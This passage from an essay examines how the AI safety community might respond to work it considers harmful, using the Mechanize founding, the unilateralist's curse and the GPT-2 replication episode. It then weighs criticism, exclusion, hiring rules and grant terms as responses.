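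The benchmarks may have sped up AI in a simpler way. When a benchmark tests something that models do badly, AI companies will train their models to score better on it. Many people in the community were unhappy to learn in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. That complaint is about work Epoch did openly under its own name, and it would apply even if the three founders had never left.

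On this evidence, the founders probably didn't break any explicit obligation, but they did lose some trust. Leong called the launch "a massive burning of the commons", because a forecasting group needs staff with a range of views and outsiders who share information with them freely. A safety researcher who had talked openly to Besiroglu in 2024 could reasonably be more guarded with the next forecaster who asked how AI agents fail.

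## What a community can do about work it thinks harmful

A researcher who shares less with the next forecaster helps uphold a community norm, a shared expectation about conduct that is backed by advice, praise, criticism, money and exclusion instead of law. Founders can reasonably ask why they should accept this pressure. Mechanize was legal, its founders had thought about AI risk for years, and they probably believed they were doing good.

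### Why a founder's own judgement isn't enough

The best-known explanation for why harmful projects get started is the unilateralist's curse, which is that the person who most overrates a risky project is the most likely to start it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this happens even when everyone in a group wants what is best for all and estimates the project's value honestly, as long as each member can go ahead without the others' consent.

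Suppose ten founders, none of them greedy or careless, separately consider the same harmful start-up, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. With 20 founders, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to about 88%.

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A project with a true value of −1 looks good to about 16% of people, so in a group of four there is an even chance that someone starts it. A project with a value of −3 looks good to about one person in 740, and a group of ten would start it only about 1% of the time. The curse therefore hardly matters for plainly terrible ideas, and matters mainly for ideas that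 sensible people disagree about, which are the ones this community argues over.

#### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for people to share what they know before anyone acts. Epoch did something similar with its research by having staff announce what they planned to publish so that colleagues could object. In the discussion under *Announcing Epoch*, a member of Epoch recalled three in-depth conversations about particular pieces of work. None led to a substantive change, though the same person remembered at least three other decisions that Epoch had made with such dangers in mind. Talking doesn't always produce agreement, as with Barnett, who had been arguing with his critics for years before he co-founded Mechanize.

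A founder can also correct for the curse on their own. Their decision only makes a difference if nobody else would start the company, and in that case others who are no less sensible have presumably looked at the idea and rejected it. A founder should therefore ask how good the idea is likely to be, given that they rate it more highly than anyone else does. Careful bidders at auctions similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually someone who overestimated it.

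*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, works out what happens if everybody reasons like this. They can't all hold back whatever they think, because then nobody's silence would mean anything and each could go back to trusting their own impression. The stable outcome is that people who like the idea go ahead only some of the time. For 15 people who are each right 75% of the time, it's about 15% of the time. The table applies the post's formulas to that group, for a project that is equally likely to be good or harmful:

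| How the 15 people decide | A harmful project goes ahead | A good project doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each allows for being the biggest fan | 43% | 18% |
| They take a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Private caution helps, but voting works much better. Bostrom and colleagues also favor voting, though they note that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias. Their best real example is a group of American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They paused the work until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced safety guidelines.

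It's harder to say who should vote on an AI start-up. If only people who could found one get a vote, the result will lean towards going ahead, since people who thought the technology too dangerous mostly never learned to build it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem, and also ask whether someone who plans to ignore the result should get a vote.

A vote is less reliable when the voters copy one another. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, noted that if most of a group takes its opinion from one guru, the majority view is one person's view. AI safety people read the same two websites, so 15 of them might be worth only three independent opinions. If each person is right 75% of the time, a majority of 15 independent voters is wrong about 2% of the time, while a majority of three is wrong 16% of the time. The commenter's advice was "Think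 unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that people should form their own views but act on the combined ones.

#### What deference costs

The same rule blocks good projects that most people misjudge. Suppose ten founders each independently have a 30% chance of recognising that an idea is excellent. If any of them can act alone, there is a 97% chance that at least one pursues it. If the idea needs six votes out of ten, the chance that it goes ahead falls to 5%.

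Bostrom and colleagues admit this and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have lost a vote among them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and others, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the risk of losing funding or promotion. AI safety is another example, since Yudkowsky would surely have lost if AI researchers had voted in 2005 on whether anyone should study the dangers of superintelligence.

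Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past. Their advice to defer to others is meant for fields where people don't already hold back too much. Founders of AI companies are hardly holding back, and investors have given Mirendil alone $1.2 billion in 2026. There is a decent case that these founders should defer more, but almost none that someone starting a music app should.

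The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing and that people differ only in their estimates. But Barnett and his critics disagree partly about how much future generations count. A vote could show that most people disagree with him about that, but not that he is wrong.

### What members can do, from mild to severe

The unilateralist's curse applies to critics too. If any one of ten people can stop a good project by attacking it, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the project has about a 65% chance of being stopped. This is a good reason to start with mild responses, which do less damage if the critic is wrong.

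#### A private conversation

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for things like spam and fake news. Connor Leahy, then a student and later a founder of Conjecture, spent about 200 hours building a copy, which he planned to release on July 1. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post, he first wrote 11,000 words explaining his reasons and asked readers to change his mind.

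Three people from OpenAI talked to Leahy for an hour. He liked them but still wasn't convinced. Buck Shlegeris, who was then at MIRI, was more persuasive with a more general argument. He argued that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of waiting when a colleague was worried. Leahy did not release the model, although he still stood by most of what he had written.

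This took a few hours and left everyone on good terms, but it achieved little directly. The copy was weaker than the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already released. Persuading one person also doesn't help much if someone else goes ahead, and within months Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their own copy in *OpenGPT-2*. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought such copies had made OpenAI's caution pointless.

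Leahy was also unusually easy to persuade, because he had asked people to try. One commenter guessed that he would have released the model out of spite if people had made the same arguments abusively. Another disagreed, because Leahy had answered plenty of snarky comments on their merits. Shlegeris confirmed that he wouldn't have got in touch if Leahy hadn't announced his plan publicly. If a founder keeps a plan secret until launch, nobody can argue against it beforehand, and by then abandoning it would let down staff and investors.

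#### Criticising an organisation

A private conversation doesn't reach donors and job applicants, who may have the most use for the information. In late 2025 Samin, the critic of Anthropic, published *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*. Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Habryka had said he would be fine with AI companies using Lighthaven to recruit staff to work on AI capabilities, perhaps at a higher price. Samin knew donors who regretted their gifts when they heard this, because they had thought they were paying for a place that helps humanity survive.

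Habryka replied that many of the post's claims were false, but he didn't dispute this one. He might charge three or four times the normal price, or more. He also thought that at a high enough price, the event would almost certainly cost the company more than it gained. That is a bit odd, because a company that agrees to a price usually expects to gain more than it pays. He could have argued more simply that Lightcone would do more good with the money than the event would do harm.

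Donors therefore learned something true that they cared about. But Samin's post also raised a quarrel over whether Habryka should have honoured a request, made after the fact, not to use some information against a third party, and it complained about how links opened on phones. Much of Habryka's answer was about the quarrel, and readers interested in the venue policy had to search for it.

#### Criticising a person

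Elmore's "traitor" reply to Besiroglu is probably the harshest well-known case. Fortune also quotes a sadder reply from someone who took the launch as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to frontier capability work, and had hoped the news wouldn't come from Besiroglu himself.

Such criticism warns others who might share information with the person, and it may make the next founder hesitate. But it is easy to get wrong. One forum member accused Barnett of taking money from people who wanted to slow AI down and using the results to speed it up. Barnett answered that, as far as he knew, the grant had never mentioned slowing AI, and that Mechanize didn't plan to make meaningful use of tools or data from his earlier jobs. The accuser then corrected the part about the funders' aims. Leong still wanted to know what "meaningful" covered, and Barnett complained that people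 were treating the charge as credible until he could disprove it. He had a point, since nobody had offered evidence for the charge.

In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a 2023 EA Forum discussion, Habryka criticised William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. He wrote that in eight years he had seen MacAskill give up some of the community's health and intellectual integrity for popularity and prestige about a dozen times. He said that others shared his opinion and that ordinary members deserved to hear it. Someone who seemed to know MacAskill better doubted that he was motivated by popularity and prestige, because MacAskill appeared to find public work stressful and to do it out of duty.

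Habryka later talked to MacAskill about those years, then withdrew or qualified several details, including a claim about how MacAskill had spent his time as a chief executive. He stood by most of what he had written. The conversation corrected mistakes that a long public thread had missed, and it would have been more useful before Habryka posted.

#### Whether to criticise individuals at all

An EA Forum post asked members not to criticise effective altruists who "sell out", because outsiders can't know a person's reasons. Somebody who joins an AI company may have debts, a sick parent, or a plan to learn a skill and leave. The reply was that people have most of their impact through their careers, so a movement that cares about impact should base members' standing on their careers. It would be strange to admire someone for giving away a tenth of their salary without asking what they did to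 earn it.

Both sides have a point, and critics can respect both by separating what people do from why they do it. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the harmful project happens even though everyone means well, so a critic need not allege a bad motive. A participant in the MacAskill thread wanted to punish behaviour regardless of the intentions behind it. Habryka found it unhelpful to ask whether someone means well, because he thought almost everybody who causes harm has a story in which they are doing good.

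A founder's motives matter when choosing a response. One who is honestly mistaken may change course after a conversation, but one who is motivated by money probably won't. People who know the founder can judge those motives privately, while public critics can stick to what the company does and why it seems harmful.

The objection about hidden reasons is also much stronger for employees than for founders. Mechanize published its plan on its website, so anyone could read it and disagree. But someone who hears that an acquaintance has joined a frontier company doesn't even know which team that person is on.

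#### Lower standing

Members can also think less of someone, and so give their advice less weight or not ask them to speak. This can be surprisingly powerful. One forum member said they were vegan partly because they wanted clever people they admired to like them, and thought the same pressure would affect people's choices about AI jobs. Another resolved to tell capability researchers that their work was very harmful while staying friendly with them.

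A crypto venture group made its members earn their good standing by promising in advance to give all profits above $2 million, after tax, to effective altruist causes. The group didn't expect anyone to believe its members were altruistic without such a promise.

When a community quietly lowers someone's standing because of their work, nobody has to state a reason, so the person can't answer it. Funding also affects whose standing falls, since people who live on donations from Anthropic's staff will find it awkward to look down on working there.

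#### Refusing money or a venue

Funders can stop a project by refusing it money, but only if they all refuse. When there are many funders, a project needs only one that overrates it, so the unilateralist's curse applies again. When one funder dominates, as Coefficient Giving does in AI safety, a single mistaken refusal can stop a good project. A company like Mechanize doesn't need any of these funders, since venture investors have far more money than all of them combined.

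A community can withdraw a venue, as Lightcone did. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* announced the closure of a shared office in Berkeley, which Lightcone had opened in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. The office had cost about $3 million to run in 2022. Lightcone closed it partly because it suspected that a lot of alignment research was hard to tell apart from capability research, and that people worried about AI had produced much of the progress towards it.

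If that was right, closing the office ended some support for harmful work. But everyone else who used the building also lost their desk. One reader couldn't see how the office had done harm, even if Lightcone was right about the rest.

#### Exclusion

Excluding a company can keep it from meeting recruits and from hearing what safety researchers tell one another. In about 2022, a forum member asked why nobody shunned the capability researchers and AI salespeople they kept meeting at community events. Someone who sold AI had just mostly shrugged off the member's questions about ethics. The member thought the community would surely shun a lobbyist for nuclear arms makers, and that building AI was worse.

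Some objected that capability researchers greatly outnumber safety researchers, so shunning them could turn them against safety without slowing anything down. The member answered that a person's standing among friends is what counts, whatever the rest of the world thinks. Others said that capability work teaches skills that people later use for safety, but the member doubted that most ever moved on to safety work, and nobody had figures. Some also raised the familiar objection that less careful people would fill the jobs. For much the same reason, another writer warned that a shaming campaign would most damage the companies whose staff care what safety people think.

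Four years later, someone who had argued against ostracism wrote that its advocate had been significantly closer to the truth. But the writer now thought both of them should have asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between safety and capability research, which a community would need in order to know whom to exclude.

After publishing a post critical of Lightcone, Samin reported that Lighthaven had banned him and put his name on a list it shared with people who hold events there. He could understand a host keeping out somebody they expected to clash with, but he found it odd that a well-known accelerationist who called the community enemy territory could still attend parties at the venue. This is only Samin's account, and hosts sometimes have good reasons that they don't publish. Still, when hosts decide whom to exclude, they will probably give much more weight to their own quarrels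 than to a person's effect on AI progress.

### Rules proposed after Mechanize

Mechanize's launch in April 2025 led people to suggest rules that would apply before anything went wrong. A commenter objected to Leong that a forecasting group which hires only people worried about AI will produce only worrying forecasts, and anyone proposing one of these rules has to answer that objection.

#### Hiring for shared values

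Leong thought forecasting groups should hire more carefully. The commenter saw only two options for a group like Epoch. It could accept that some staff would later do things its funders hated, or it could hire believers and get biased forecasts. Someone else suggested a third option, which was to hire people who favor caution but differ in their forecasts. Some people expect powerful AI to take decades but think it dangerous whenever it comes, and others put the risk as low as 1 in 1,000 but still consider that too high to justify rushing.

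In an invented example, ten forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.05%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. Their median is 5%. If a group refuses to hire anyone below 2%, it excludes three of them, and the median of the rest doubles to 10%. If it turns away only the first, who would happily speed AI up, the median stays at 5%.

Asking applicants what they would do about the risk therefore distorts the forecasts much less than asking how large they think it is. But it can still screen out people who think faster AI is good, and they may be the quickest to spot a weak argument that all their colleagues want to believe.

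Another commenter thought character mattered more than opinions, and would watch for people who are strongly attracted to money or lack self-awareness. That's sensible, though interviewers can't expect many applicants to admit to either.

#### Why optimists are harder to keep

The participant in Leong's thread who worried about how easily optimists find profitable work called this gap in rewards "epistemically toxic". The gap can distort a group's forecasts even if every member is honest. If a group starts with ten optimists and ten pessimists, and each year a fifth of the remaining optimists leave to found or join AI companies, about five optimists are left after three years. The group's forecasts get gloomier although nobody has changed their mind, while the optimists who left have more money to spread their views.

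Pessimists have some financial incentives too, because much of the money from safety funders pays people whose jobs depend on AI seeming dangerous. AI companies offer much more money, but a salary from a safety charity is still enough to matter to a researcher with rent to pay.

#### Grant terms and unspent money

Funders could write grants that set out what happens to unspent money if the recipient's views change. One commenter asked whether Epoch should have offered to return its unspent money, and argued by comparison that a progressive campaign group that turns moderate shouldn't spend progressives' donations on its new cause. Someone else asked whether 80,000 Hours would then owe refunds for turning its attention to AI.

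The comparison fits a campaign group, which donors pay to promote a conclusion, better than a forecasting group, which they pay to find one. If a group of ten must return its remaining $3 million on becoming less worried, a reassuring forecast would put all ten out of work. The commenter's objection applies even more strongly to this rule than to selective hiring, because the rule penalizes existing staff for learning good news.

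A better clause would depend on what the group does. If it stops forecasting and starts selling training data to AI companies, it returns the money. If it publishes a report saying that the danger is small, it keeps the money, and the funder can decide later whether to pay for another. Shorter grants would also limit what a funder can lose. But after the crypto exchange FTX, a major funder, collapsed in 2022, many people argued for longer grants, so that charities wouldn't live in fear of one donor. Needing a renewal every year also gives a forecaster good reason to say what the donor wants to hear.

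#### Limits on former staff

Governments often restrict what officials may do for a while after they leave, partly so that they don't appear to be profiting from public service. A forum member thought something similar might suit AI safety, and gave the example of a lawyer who spends several years learning the trade at an environmental charity and then goes straight to a timber company. The member said this lawyer has let the charity down, even if the contract allowed the move.

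Barnett called a permanent duty to past funders absurd. The forum member agreed that the duty shouldn't be permanent but thought one for a limited time was normal, though they would probably have cleared Barnett of wrongdoing anyway.

This rule is least open to the objection, because a group can hire people with any opinion and let them publish it. But it isn't quite neutral, because an optimist could lose a fortune by waiting a year to found an AI company, so some optimists would refuse the job. Pessimists lose nothing, since they didn't want to found one. A group can reduce this effect by paying forecasters while they wait, but it would have to find a funder willing to cover that.

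The community would have to enforce the wait mostly through reputation, because California, where many AI companies are, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor or starting one. Somebody who broke a promise to wait would face criticism and perhaps lose future grants, but few founders who could make $1 billion would mind that much.

### What a workable norm needs

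The community first needs to define narrowly what work it objects to. The call for ostracism failed largely because nobody could say where capability work begins, and the office closure affected people whom Lightcone had no complaint about. A norm could instead cover founding or leading a company whose main product makes frontier models more capable or automates AI research. That would include Mirendil, and Mechanize from the time it turned to software engineering. It would exclude art apps, junior engineers and nearly everyone doing safety research. Some cases would still be hard to judge, such as Goodfire, whose interpretability tools may also help companies train models. In those cases, people should probably do no more than talk to those involved.

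People also need to know before they act what the community would object to and why. Much of the anger at Mechanize was about a promise that nobody had asked its founders to make, and members argued for years over whether Anthropic had promised to stay behind the frontier. The crypto group avoided this problem by writing down its promise before its members had money, when they were all still willing to agree to it. A written rule also protects the people it applies to, because critics who have stated their objections in advance will find it harder to single out someone they merely dislike, and founders can dispute the rule before they have investors.

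Finally, the norm has to allow honest dissent, or it will suppress the information it depends on. Ellsberg would have lost the vote, and forecasters won't look for good news if finding it means refunding a grant. People should be able to publish the view that AI is safe, or that faster AI is better, without losing their job or their invitations. They should also hear any complaint about them privately and have a few days to answer before it goes public, since MacAskill's critic and Barnett's accuser both had to correct themselves afterwards.

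A funder could put these terms in a grant letter. Staff could publish whatever they conclude. For a year after leaving, senior staff would not found or lead a company that sells training data or RL environments to frontier AI companies, and the grant would pay part of their salary during that year. After that, anyone planning to found or lead such a company would tell the funder a month ahead and listen to any objections, but could then proceed.

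If Epoch's funder had written such a letter, and everyone had kept to it, the three founders could not have launched Mechanize until about April 2026, a year later than they did. The middle guess is that the company sped AI up by one day over 16 months. At that rate, the year's delay would have prevented about 18 hours of speedup. Epoch would have had to offer more money to hire the same people, and it might not have got all three.
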